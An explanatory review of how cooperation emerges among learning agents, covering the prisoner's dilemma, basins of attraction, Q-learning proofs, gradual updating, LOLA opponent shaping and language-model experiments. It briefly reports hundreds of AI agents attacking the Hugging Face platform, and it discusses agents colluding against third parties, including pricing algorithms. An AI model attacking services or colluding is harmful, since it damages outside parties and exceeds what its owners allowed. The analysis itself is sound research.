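# How cooperation arises among learning agents, and whether shaping what they learn makes it more likely

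## What the claim says and what would count as cooperation

A learning agent is a program that changes its behavior based on the rewards it receives. When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Agents that each learn to increase their own reward often settle into behavior that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. In some conditions they learn to cooperate instead, without being told to. Several research groups now claim that a designer can make this more likely by changing what the agents learn.

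*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, Google, 2026) argues that self-interested agents come to cooperate if they train against sufficiently varied partners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, Mila, 2025) argues that a different learning rule leads language models to cooperate. The practical concern in both papers is agents that work for different owners. Piche and colleagues give the example of web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and accidentally knocked some of them offline. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a project of the psychologists Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, starts from the same worry that agents can each serve their user faithfully and still produce outcomes that no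 user wanted.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Two players choose separately, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the most common payoffs in the literature. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

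| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Neither can do better by changing only its own move, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.

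In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, usually with a fixed chance after each round that the game continues. The payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation must then exceed the average of 5 and 0, or the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Each player can now respond to what the other did earlier, so cooperation can be worthwhile because defecting today may bring a penalty tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes, however, that permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, so cooperation isn't guaranteed.

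An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen. In the iterated game, a policy that depends only on the previous round consists of five probabilities, one for cooperating on the first move and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Four strategies of this kind appear throughout the literature. The table gives their scores under the payoffs above, with each strategy's own total first.

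| Strategy | Rule | Ten rounds against always-defect | Two copies, after one defects by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Defect in every round | 10 to 10 | They were defecting already |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the co-player's last move | 9 to 14 | They take turns at defecting, without end |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the co-player defects, then defect for good | 9 to 14 | Both end up defecting for good |
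| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | Cooperate first; after that, cooperate if both players made the same move last time, otherwise defect | 5 to 30 | Both defect once, then cooperate again |

Pavlov recovers well from accidents but does badly against an opponent that always defects, because it cooperates with that opponent every second round. No strategy is best in general, since how well one does depends on who else is playing. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against more than sixty entries. In a later tournament that closely followed his design, it came fourteenth out of fifty.

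These strategies are fixed, but a learning agent changes its policy as it plays. It starts with some policy, often a random one, and shifts it towards whatever brought more reward. In self-play, the agent plays with a copy of itself. The starting policy and the moves the agent tries depend partly on chance. A number called the seed fixes all the random choices in one training run, so researchers repeat the run with other seeds to find out how much of a result is luck.

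### What "emergence" covers

Emergent cooperation is cooperation that is neither programmed nor directly rewarded. A program written to play tit-for-tat does not qualify. Nor does one set of agents in Piche and colleagues' experiments, which learned from the sum of both players' rewards and so were directly rewarded for cooperating. The agents of Weis and colleagues do qualify, because each maximises its own return and treats the other as part of its environment, yet the pairs end up cooperating.

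Cooperation in this sense differs from teamwork, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) separates team games, where all agents receive one shared reward, from mixed-motive games, where each has its own. Members of a team may struggle to work out whose action earned the reward, but none of them gains by letting the others down. Teamwork can also look spontaneous when agents have been trained for it. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and organised themselves into teams without being prompted to. But OpenAI now sometimes trains its models among other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to reach objectives together, according to interviews with its researcher Noam Brown summarised in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms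 could be the next "scaling law"*. On his account, this training explains much of the agents' readiness to work together.

Agreeing on a convention is another matter. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, gives the example of two friends who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go together, the one who prefers that concert gets 2 and the other gets 1; if they split up, both get 0. They may disagree about which concert to choose, but once they have settled on one, neither has a reason to deviate.

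Collusion can meet every requirement of a social dilemma, but the agents gain at an outsider's expense, as in a cartel. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks counts it as a separate failure, alongside conflict and miscoordination. Colluding agents need not behave any differently from honest partners, because only the harm to a third party makes their behavior collusion. A method that raises cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma may also raise collusion, but the experiment couldn't show this because the game has no third party.

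### What a designer can change

Work on the claim intervenes at five points.

- The learning rule. Piche and colleagues use Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, which means choosing one's actions or updates so as to steer what a co-player learns. The rule strengthens actions that benefit the co-player when the agent itself has lately done well, and weakens them when it has lately done badly.
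- The training partners. In Weis and colleagues' set-up, each agent plays half its games against another learner and half against simple policies whose five numbers come from a random draw.
- The rewards. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs for one player, so that mutual cooperation pays that player best.
- The training data. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, fine-tune some language-model agents on examples and place them in groups, with the aim of spreading cooperative behaviour to the rest.
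- The available information. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) brings reputation into a model of agents that learn among neighbours.

More information does not always help agents cooperate. When Weis and colleagues told their agents whom they were facing, cooperation collapsed. Changing the rewards raises a different problem, because the more directly a new reward targets cooperation, the less of that cooperation is emergent. If a designer rewards agents for cooperating and they do, the result shows only that the learning algorithm works.

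### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure of cooperation is how often agents choose cooperative actions. Another is joint payoff, the total that all players earn. The most demanding is reciprocity that resists exploitation, which requires an agent to cooperate with those who cooperate and stop when a co-player takes advantage of it.

With the payoffs above, these measures can give different results. Suppose three pairs of players each cooperate in exactly half of their moves. The first pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and earns a joint average of 4 per round. The players in the second take turns exploiting each other and earn 5, split evenly over time. In the third, one player always cooperates and the other always defects, so they also earn 5, but the defector gets all of it. The cooperation rate is the same for all three pairs, and the joint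 payoff is the same for the second and third. Du and colleagues note that one could use the reward of the worst-off agent, or a measure of inequality, instead of the sum. Either would rank the third pair below the first, whereas the sum ranks it above.

In Piche and colleagues' game Trust-and-Split, two language-model agents exchange messages and then each propose how to divide some coins, which are worth ten times as much to one agent as to the other. Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards earned 49.9 each per round when paired together, close to the game's maximum. Against agents that had learned to be greedy, they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less together, at 41.6 each, but held the greedy agents to 30.0 while earning 26.2 themselves. The summed-reward agents are therefore better cooperators when judged by joint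 payoff among copies, but much worse when judged by resistance to exploitation.

Even the cooperation rate is hard to define once a game has more than two moves. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) honestly reported what they had been told in private, then claimed all the coins in their proposals. This counts as cooperation if we score the messages but not if we score the proposals.

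In a course unit, the Cooperative AI Foundation calls the formal definition of a cooperative agent an open research question. It asks readers whether they would choose an assistant that always puts the common good first or one that looks after their interests, and supposes that most people would choose the second. That is a good reason to put weight on resistance to exploitation, because few people would deploy an agent that anyone can exploit, however well it cooperates with copies of itself.

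### Probability out of what?

An intervention raises "the probability of cooperation" if cooperation occurs in a larger share of cases, usually training runs. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, nine out of ten ordinary runs of a stag hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating but only if both do, ended with both players in the poorer outcome. In two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs with Advantage Alignment, the agents turned greedy. Such counts depend on when researchers measure cooperation and which runs they include. Some of the pairs that Weis and colleagues trained with a standard algorithm moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection, depending on the seed. The researchers had also searched beforehand for the best-performing settings for that algorithm, so the resulting rate is for well-tuned runs.

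Another measure of cooperation is the share of starting points from which learning leads to it. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) maps the basins of attraction of two learners, the sets of starting policies from which learning ends at a given outcome. Where there are several basins, the same learners in the same game can reach different outcomes. *Emergence of cooperation* likewise has a range of settings in which both high and low cooperation can persist. The share that leads to cooperation then depends on how likely each starting point is, and language models do not start at random, because earlier training has already shaped their behavior. The starting point does not always determine the outcome, however. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), chance fluctuations move some agents from defection to cooperation.

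A success rate across games or model families is hard to define, because nobody has a list of all games or all models to sample fairly from. Piche and colleagues tested three games. Their successes with Advantage Alignment all come from one model family, Qwen 2.5. When they tried the method on Olmo 3, from another family, all three runs broke down and the output became malformed. Those runs produced neither cooperation nor defection, so anyone computing a success rate has to decide how to count them.

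For anyone who will use learning agents, the most important measure is the share of future deployments in which the agents cooperate. Nobody can calculate that share, because the co-players, stakes and models in those deployments do not exist yet.

### Three claims in one

"Shaping what agents learn makes cooperation more likely" can therefore mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

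The claim may mean only that cooperation can arise among self-interested learners. A single well-documented case is enough to show this, and Weis and colleagues provide one.

The claim that shaping what agents learn makes cooperation more likely can mean that an intervention raises the rate of cooperation in the settings where researchers have tested it. Showing this requires a comparison, ideally an ablation, which repeats the experiment with one ingredient removed. In an ablation that Weis and colleagues ran over ten random seeds, agents that trained only against one another ended in mutual defection, while agents that also met varied partners cooperated.

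It can also mean that the rise in cooperation carries over to the target setting, the situation about which somebody wants a conclusion. Weis and colleagues' agents are small neural networks that play one game with two moves. Their paper presents its findings as a route to cooperation among foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind current AI products, because these also adapt to what happens within an interaction and train on diverse material. The resemblance makes the idea worth testing but does not show what such models would do. Piche and colleagues tried their method on a new model in the same game, with the prompt and settings unchanged, and it failed. Three runs without retuning are weak evidence against the method, but they show that success on one model cannot be assumed for the next.

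## Mathematical results on when learners settle on cooperation

Whether cooperation can last in the iterated prisoner's dilemma depends on four payoffs and one probability. The payoffs are the temptation to defect against a cooperator (T, 5 in the table above), the reward for mutual cooperation (R, 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P, 1) and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (S, 0). The probability, δ, is the chance that the game continues after each round. Most papers call δ the discount factor, because the mathematics is the same for an endless game in which each round counts δ times as much as the one before.

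### Why stable cooperation need not be likely

Suppose both players use grim trigger, so that a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player who goes on cooperating gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

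With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cooperating brings 7.5 in total and defecting brings 6.5. At δ = 0.4, defecting brings more, about 5.7 compared with 5 for cooperating.

Cooperation can be stable under this condition, but learners aren't guaranteed to reach it, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. Against a co-player who always defects, each act of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by P − S = 1 and brings no later benefit.

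The same problem arises for agents that learn. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) study learners that remember a limited number of past rounds, and prove that if learning starts close enough to a strict equilibrium (one where any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff) and takes small enough steps, it will very probably stay there. Patient players have a great many such equilibria. With the payoffs above, some give both players an average close to 3. Others give one player about 4.2 and the other about 1.2, as when one player accepts being exploited in 60% of rounds because permanent defection would give it only 1. The theorem identifies equilibria that learners could settle on, but not which one they will reach. Economists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

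### Basins of attraction as a stand-in for probability

Theorists usually use basins of attraction to study when learners settle on cooperation, and treat the probability of cooperation as the chance that a random starting point lies in a cooperative basin.

In this example, everyone in a large population plays either tit-for-tat or always-defect. Random pairs play the iterated game, which lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or 2.5 rounds at δ = 0.6 and 10 at δ = 0.9. The table gives the average total payoff for the player named first.

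| Meeting | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | 7.5 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat against always-defect | 1.5 | 9 |
| Always-defect against tit-for-tat | 6.5 | 14 |
| Always-defect against always-defect | 2.5 | 10 |

Let x be tit-for-tat's share of the population. At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x on average, while a defector earns 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat does better if 17x > 1, which means its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. At δ = 0.6, the averages are 1.5 + 6x and 2.5 + 4x, so tit-for-tat does better only if its share exceeds 1/2.

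Replicator dynamics is a standard rule for how such shares change over time. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. With two strategies, the rule is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(average payoff of tit-for-tat − average payoff of always-defect).

At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is x(1 − x)(17x − 1), which is negative when x is below 1/17 and positive when x is above it. A population that starts with 5% tit-for-tat players therefore ends up with only defectors, and one that starts with 7% ends up with only tit-for-tat players.

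If the starting share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it exceeds 1/2 half of the time and 1/17 in 16 cases out of 17. Raising δ from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore raises the chance of cooperation from 50% to 94%.

These percentages depend on the assumption that starting shares are uniformly distributed, and there is rarely any evidence for that. In the same game, the same change in δ would raise the chance of cooperation from zero to 100% if reciprocators always started between 10% and 40%. If they always started below 5%, the chance would stay at zero because they would never reach either threshold.

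For these payoffs, the threshold at any δ above 0.5 is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). It approaches 1 as δ falls to 0.5, where the grim-trigger condition only just holds, so cooperation can be stable near that point and still have almost no basin of attraction. At δ = 0.92 the threshold is 4.5%, so a few of the populations that start below 5% would reach cooperation.

The example also includes only two strategies, and replicator dynamics never introduces new ones. At δ = 0.6, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating would earn 7.8 against tit-for-tat, more than the 7.5 that tit-for-tat earns against itself, so such a player could invade a population of tit-for-tat players. At δ = 0.9 the invasion would fail, because alternating earns 26.3 and tit-for-tat earns 30.

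In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) use the same threshold to predict how often learning algorithms will cooperate. They replace tit-for-tat with grim trigger, which doesn't change the threshold because the two strategies earn the same as each other, both when playing against themselves and when playing against always-defect.

### How Q-learners can get from defection to cooperation

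Replicator dynamics describes populations, whereas most experiments use individual learners. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites earlier work that links the two by showing that a noisy version of replicator dynamics approximates one kind of Q-learning. But that derivation covers only learners without memory, which cannot reward or punish other agents.

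Q-learning is among the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a). Each is an estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the highest-valued action from then on. If the agent remembers one round, there are four states and two actions, so the table holds eight numbers. After a move that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent updates one of them:

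Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The agent usually takes the action with the higher value, but with a small probability ε it explores by trying another action. The rule does not refer to cooperation or to the co-player, so a Q-learner is a naive learner.

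*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learners in self-play can start out always defecting and end up playing Pavlov. This requires Pavlov to be stable. A player who defects against a Pavlov player gets T, then P while both defect, and then R again as cooperation resumes. Defecting therefore leaves the player worse off if R + δR > T + δP, which means δ > (T − R)/(R − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1, so no discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition, because one round of punishment is too mild to deter a gain of 2. The theorem therefore applies only to games in which cooperation is worth more than it is here.

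If R is 4, the threshold drops to 1/3. In this example, δ is 0.6, the players don't explore, both defected in the last round, and the table starts with these values. Defecting also has the higher value in the two states omitted here, where one player cooperated and the other defected.

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 7 | 8 |

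Defecting has the higher value everywhere, so the agents begin by always defecting. The proof follows them through three phases.

1. Permanent defection is really worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. As the agents defect, their estimate of its value slides from 5 towards 2.5. When it passes below 4, they start to cooperate after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call this policy lose-shift.
2. The agents now alternate. They cooperate after mutual defection, then defect after mutual cooperation. This drags the value of defecting after mutual cooperation down from 8 towards about 5.3. When it passes below 7, they go on cooperating after mutual cooperation, and have arrived at Pavlov.
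3. Cooperation now confirms itself. Its value after mutual cooperation rises from 7 towards 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10, and the policy doesn't change again.

The agents learn to cooperate because their starting values are optimistic, meaning that the values for cooperation are higher than anything the agents have experienced. If the 4 in the table were a 2, the value of defecting would never fall below it and the agents would defect forever. If the 7 were a 5, they would get stuck alternating in the second phase. The program's designer chooses these numbers, so this is a clear mathematical case of a designer deciding whether learners cooperate without rewarding them for it.

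For agents that explore, Bertrand and colleagues prove that they reach a cooperative policy with high probability if the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough. They tested this by running each combination of the two rates 100 times from an optimistic start. Smaller rates produced more cooperation, and an exploration rate of ε = 0.2 produced none. They also tried a small neural network, whose starting values are not set directly. They first trained it against a partner that moved at random, which taught it to defect but left its value estimates high, because a random partner cooperates half the time. When it then played against itself, it also moved to Pavlov.

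The proof assumes self-play, which Bertrand and colleagues call the major limitation of their analysis. Both agents use the same table, so they switch in the same round when the value of cooperating overtakes that of defecting. If the learners were separate, whichever tried cooperation first would get S, and its estimate of cooperation's value would fall. In simulations that Bertrand and colleagues cite, separate learners still cooperated most of the time but kept moving between strategies.

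### The effect of learning gradually

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn separately. Expected SARSA is related to Q-learning but takes the agent's own future exploration into account. Each agent holds its policy fixed for a batch of rounds while it estimates how good each action is. At the end of the batch, it moves the values it acts on part of the way towards the new estimates, whereas an abrupt learner would replace them completely. Engineers use gradual updates to keep training stable, and Martucci and colleagues show that these updates also affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

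To keep the analysis manageable, the agents can distinguish only whether both players cooperated in the last round. That leaves four strategies: always-defect, always-cooperate, a one-round version of grim trigger, and its reverse. Two agents can therefore start with any of 16 pairs of strategies. Mutual grim trigger and mutual defection are both equilibria if the discount factor lies between two thresholds. Without exploration, the lower threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the familiar grim-trigger condition. Exploration raises it, because accidental defections make a cooperative relationship less valuable. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the lower threshold is 0.50 without exploration, 0.56 if agents pick a random action 10% of the time, and 0.64 if they pick one 20% of the time. The upper threshold doesn't matter for these payoffs, since it is never below 1.

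Within this region, abrupt learners end up in mutual grim trigger from 1/4 of starting points and in mutual defection from the rest. For gradual learners, Martucci and colleagues prove that the share of starting points leading to cooperation is between 1/16 and 3/4, whatever the speed of updating. The bounds are wide because gradual learning can favor either cooperation or defection.

The clearest case is a split start, in which one agent always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each would do better by adopting the other's strategy. If the defector switches first, both play grim trigger and can start to cooperate, but if the grim-trigger player switches first, both defect. When the agents learn abruptly, either is equally likely to switch first. When they learn gradually, each agent's values change faster the more it stands to gain, so the agent with more to gain tends to switch first.

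With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, the defector would gain 16 by cooperating with a grim-trigger player (30 instead of 14), while the grim-trigger player would gain only 1 by giving up on a defector. When updates are very gradual and exploration is rare, the formula for a split start gives a 1 − ½ × 1/16, or 97%, chance of cooperation. At δ = 0.6 both gains are 1 and the chance is 50%. The same gains produced the thresholds in the tit-for-tat example, 1/(1 + 16) and 1/(1 + 1). In both models, cooperation becomes more likely as the benefit of joining a reciprocator grows relative to the loss from meeting a defector.

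The comparison can also favor defection. After rescaling, one of the games that Martucci and colleagues simulated has payoffs of 5, 4, 2.5 and 0. At δ = 0.5, the defector would gain 0.5 by cooperating, while the grim-trigger player would gain 2.5 by giving up on cooperation. From this split start, gradual learning cuts the chance of cooperation from 50% to 10%.

Guaranteeing that gradual learning helps overall requires three further conditions: the discount factor approaches 1, exploration approaches zero, and 3P + R exceeds 2 when the payoffs are scaled so that T = 1 and S = 0. The standard payoffs fail the last condition because their 3P + R is only 1.2. Unscaled payoffs of 5, 4, 2.5 and 0 for T, R, P and S meet it, and the cooperative share is then at least 34%, up from 25%. Gradual learning hurts in this same game at δ = 0.5 but helps once the agents are patient enough.

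Simulations with 2,000 runs per setting agreed with the theory. In one of them, very gradual updating enlarged the cooperative basin by close to 150%. Payoffs that don't meet the condition did about as well as those that do, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary. But the simulated agents knew the exact value of every action at each update. Martucci and colleagues have not yet worked out what happens when agents estimate those values from a limited number of rounds.

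### Random fluctuations

Other work suggests that such estimation errors can strongly affect how often learners cooperate. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) compared learners that estimate values from limited batches with an idealised version that has no sampling error. According to Martucci and colleagues, the fluctuations caused by sampling error roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation. An estimate of that frequency based on the error-free version's basins of attraction would have been far too low.

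If fluctuations never die out, agents never settle permanently. They stay near one equilibrium until a run of chance events pushes them to another. The useful measure is then the share of time they spend cooperating, which depends less on the starting point the longer they play. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, reason that this share depends on the size of the fluctuations and on the barrier to leaving an equilibrium, which is how far the agents' value estimates must move before the preferred action changes. By comparing barriers alone, they arrive at a critical discount factor above which Pavlov should be more stable than always-defect. This threshold rises with exploration and falls as mutual cooperation becomes more rewarding. They describe the argument as heuristic, so it is weaker than a proof.

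*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves a similar result for firms that learn to set prices. It examines which outcomes remain likely in the long run as random disturbances become rare. Competitive pricing remains an equilibrium, but the learning process favors collusion, and giving the firms a longer memory never reduces the paper's main measure of collusion. If the firms are identical, their joint profits can come arbitrarily close to a monopoly's.

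### Whether simulated learners behave as predicted

In laboratory experiments on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the main factors that make people cooperate are a high reward for mutual cooperation, a high chance of meeting again and a small basin of attraction for always-defect. Kasberger and colleagues tested whether the same factors affect cooperation between pairs of Q-learners. They set the payoffs at 50 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 25 for mutual defection (P) and 12 for cooperating against a defector (S). They varied the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 32, 40 or 48), the discount factor (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95) and the agents' memory (one to three rounds), and ran each combination 1,000 times.

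Cooperation generally rose with both R and δ. Across all settings, each increase of 0.1 in δ went with about nine percentage points more cooperation. The one exception was at R = 48, where cooperation fell when δ went from 0.9 to 0.95. The grim-trigger condition was necessary, since the agents never cooperated in the one combination of R and δ that violated it. But it was not sufficient, since there was almost no cooperation with R at 40 and δ at 0.5, where the condition holds comfortably.

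The size of always-defect's basin predicted whether cooperation would rise or fall much better than it predicted the level of cooperation. With R at 48 and δ at 0.5, the basin covers 38% of the possible starting shares, so drawing the starting shares uniformly would give a 62% chance of cooperation, but the agents cooperated less than 3% of the time. With δ at 0.95, the basin shrinks to 3%, which would imply a 97% chance, but cooperation stayed below about 60%.

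This may be partly because the calculation assumes cooperators play grim trigger, which Q-learners hardly ever learned. They learned tit-for-tat, Pavlov and lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected and is the intermediate stage in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. Two agents that both stop at lose-shift cooperate in every other round.

Agents that remembered two rounds cooperated about three percentage points less on average than agents that remembered one, and agents that remembered three rounds cooperated about seven points less. The pricing theorem would not lead one to expect this, but the two results concern different games and learning rules, so they don't contradict each other. Together they rule out any general advice to give agents longer memories.

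Schaefer tried to improve on basin size with a measure that also includes how strongly the dynamics pull towards each outcome. In the tit-for-tat example, the pulls towards cooperation and defection are equal at δ = 0.6, but at δ = 0.9 the pull towards cooperation is more than 2,000 times as strong. In his simulations, cooperative strategies started to appear when the ratio of the two pulls neared δ/(1 − δ), adjusted for exploration. He says he found this pattern by exploring simulated data and cannot yet derive it, so it may not hold for learners unlike the ones he simulated. The Q-learners' cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with people's.

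### What proofs cannot show

The theorem by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues applies to games with any finite number of players and actions, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium learners will reach. The basin calculations address that question, but only for the prisoner's dilemma. Even with a one-round memory and two actions, two players have 256 combinations of strategies, and Martucci and colleagues had to merge states to reduce this to 16. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language have no short list of strategies to analyze.

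The proofs also require a known learning rule, and seemingly minor details of that rule, such as the speed of updating, can change the outcome. All the learners in these results are naive, and agents that model each other's learning follow different dynamics. The results also may not carry over to language models. When Kasberger and colleagues had ChatGPT play the same games in 2024, changes in payoffs and discount factors that affected both people and Q-learners had no significant effect on it. Later models may respond differently, but a theorem about Q-learners gives no reason to expect that.

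A basin describes where learning ends, but not how long it takes, so agents in use may never get near the equilibrium that the mathematics predicts. Kasberger and colleagues stopped training only once neither agent had changed its policy for a billion rounds. Den Boer and colleagues (2026), whose critique Martucci and colleagues cite, argue that the best-known simulations of collusion between Q-learners take implausibly long to converge.

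Finally, every probability in this section depends on an assumed distribution of starting points, and how much this matters depends on the shape of the basins. In the tit-for-tat example, a single threshold separates them, so a rough estimate of the starting share is often enough to predict the outcome. A rough estimate would not be enough when the basins are more intricate. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) simulates two identical learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from 10,000 starting points. Some pairs ended in cooperation, some in defection, and some in lasting exploitation, where one player earned less than the other even though it had optimised its own strategy. A slight change in the starting point could change the outcome. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 4.5,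 exploitation disappeared and only full cooperation and full defection remained.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learners reach a given outcome. To use it to calculate the probability of that outcome, a designer has to find out where the agents actually start, sometimes very precisely. The mathematics cannot supply that information, and applying the model to the real world requires further assumptions.

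## Simulations that change the learning rule or the training partners

A naive learner improves its own reward while treating its co-player as fixed, and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma two such learners usually end up defecting. Researchers have tried two remedies in simulation. One is a learning rule that accounts for the co-player's learning. The other keeps an ordinary learning rule but changes the agents' training partners. In both cases, the leading explanation is that agents come to cooperate because each tries to exploit the other.

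### Why naive learners drift into defection

Most modern learning agents improve by gradient ascent. An agent's policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of games, the agent changes its parameters slightly in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, which is called the gradient.

Suppose a co-player cooperates with probability p after the agent has cooperated and with probability q after it has defected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates averages 3p per round in a long game, and an agent that always defects averages 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Always cooperating earns more only if 3p > 1 + 4q. If p and q are random draws between 0 and 1, this holds for one co-player in six. Most untrained co-players don't reward cooperation enough, so most learners begin by defecting more.

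The co-player is doing the same. As it learns to defect, p falls, and once p is below 1/3, cooperation cannot be the better choice even if q is zero. The agent's gradient reflects how the co-player's current policy responds to each move, but not how that policy will change after the games they have just played. A naive learner therefore never takes into account that its own defections train the co-player to defect.

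In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran 50 pairs of naive learners on a version of the game that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The pairs ended with an average of −1.98 per round, close to the result of constant mutual defection. Cooperation was possible, because the discount factor was 0.96, far above the 0.5 needed for grim trigger to sustain it with these payoffs.

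### The LOLA update

Zhang and Lesser had already designed learners that anticipate a co-player's next learning step and find the best response to it. The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, known as LOLA, also tries to influence that step. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' parameters, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected total rewards. A naive learner with step size α makes the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∂V₁/∂θ₁.

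A LOLA agent instead improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the co-player has taken one naive step, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂. For small steps this leads to the naive update plus one extra term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

- ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is the amount agent 1 gains or loses when agent 2's policy shifts.
- ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is the amount by which a change in agent 1's policy alters the step that agent 2 is about to take.
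- η is the size of that step. If it is zero, the co-player isn't learning and LOLA reduces to naive learning.

Multiplied together, they push agent 1 towards policies that make agent 2 learn something useful to agent 1.

A small example shows how this produces reciprocity. Agent 1 learns two probabilities, that of cooperating after agent 2 has cooperated and that of cooperating after agent 2 has defected. Agent 2 cooperates with the same probability in every round. All three probabilities start at 1/2, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and rewards are averages over a long game. Agent 1's reward rises at a rate of 3.5 as agent 2's probability of cooperating increases. Agent 2's gradient towards cooperating rises at a rate of 3 as agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after cooperation, and falls at a rate of 4 as agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after defection.

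| Agent 1's probability of cooperating | Naive gradient | Extra LOLA term | Total at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After agent 2 cooperated | −0.75 | 3.5 × 3 × η | +0.30 |
| After agent 2 defected | −0.75 | 3.5 × (−4) × η | −2.15 |

A naive learner becomes less likely to cooperate both after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects, so it moves towards permanent defection. With any η above 1/14, the LOLA agent becomes more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates and less likely to after its partner defects, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

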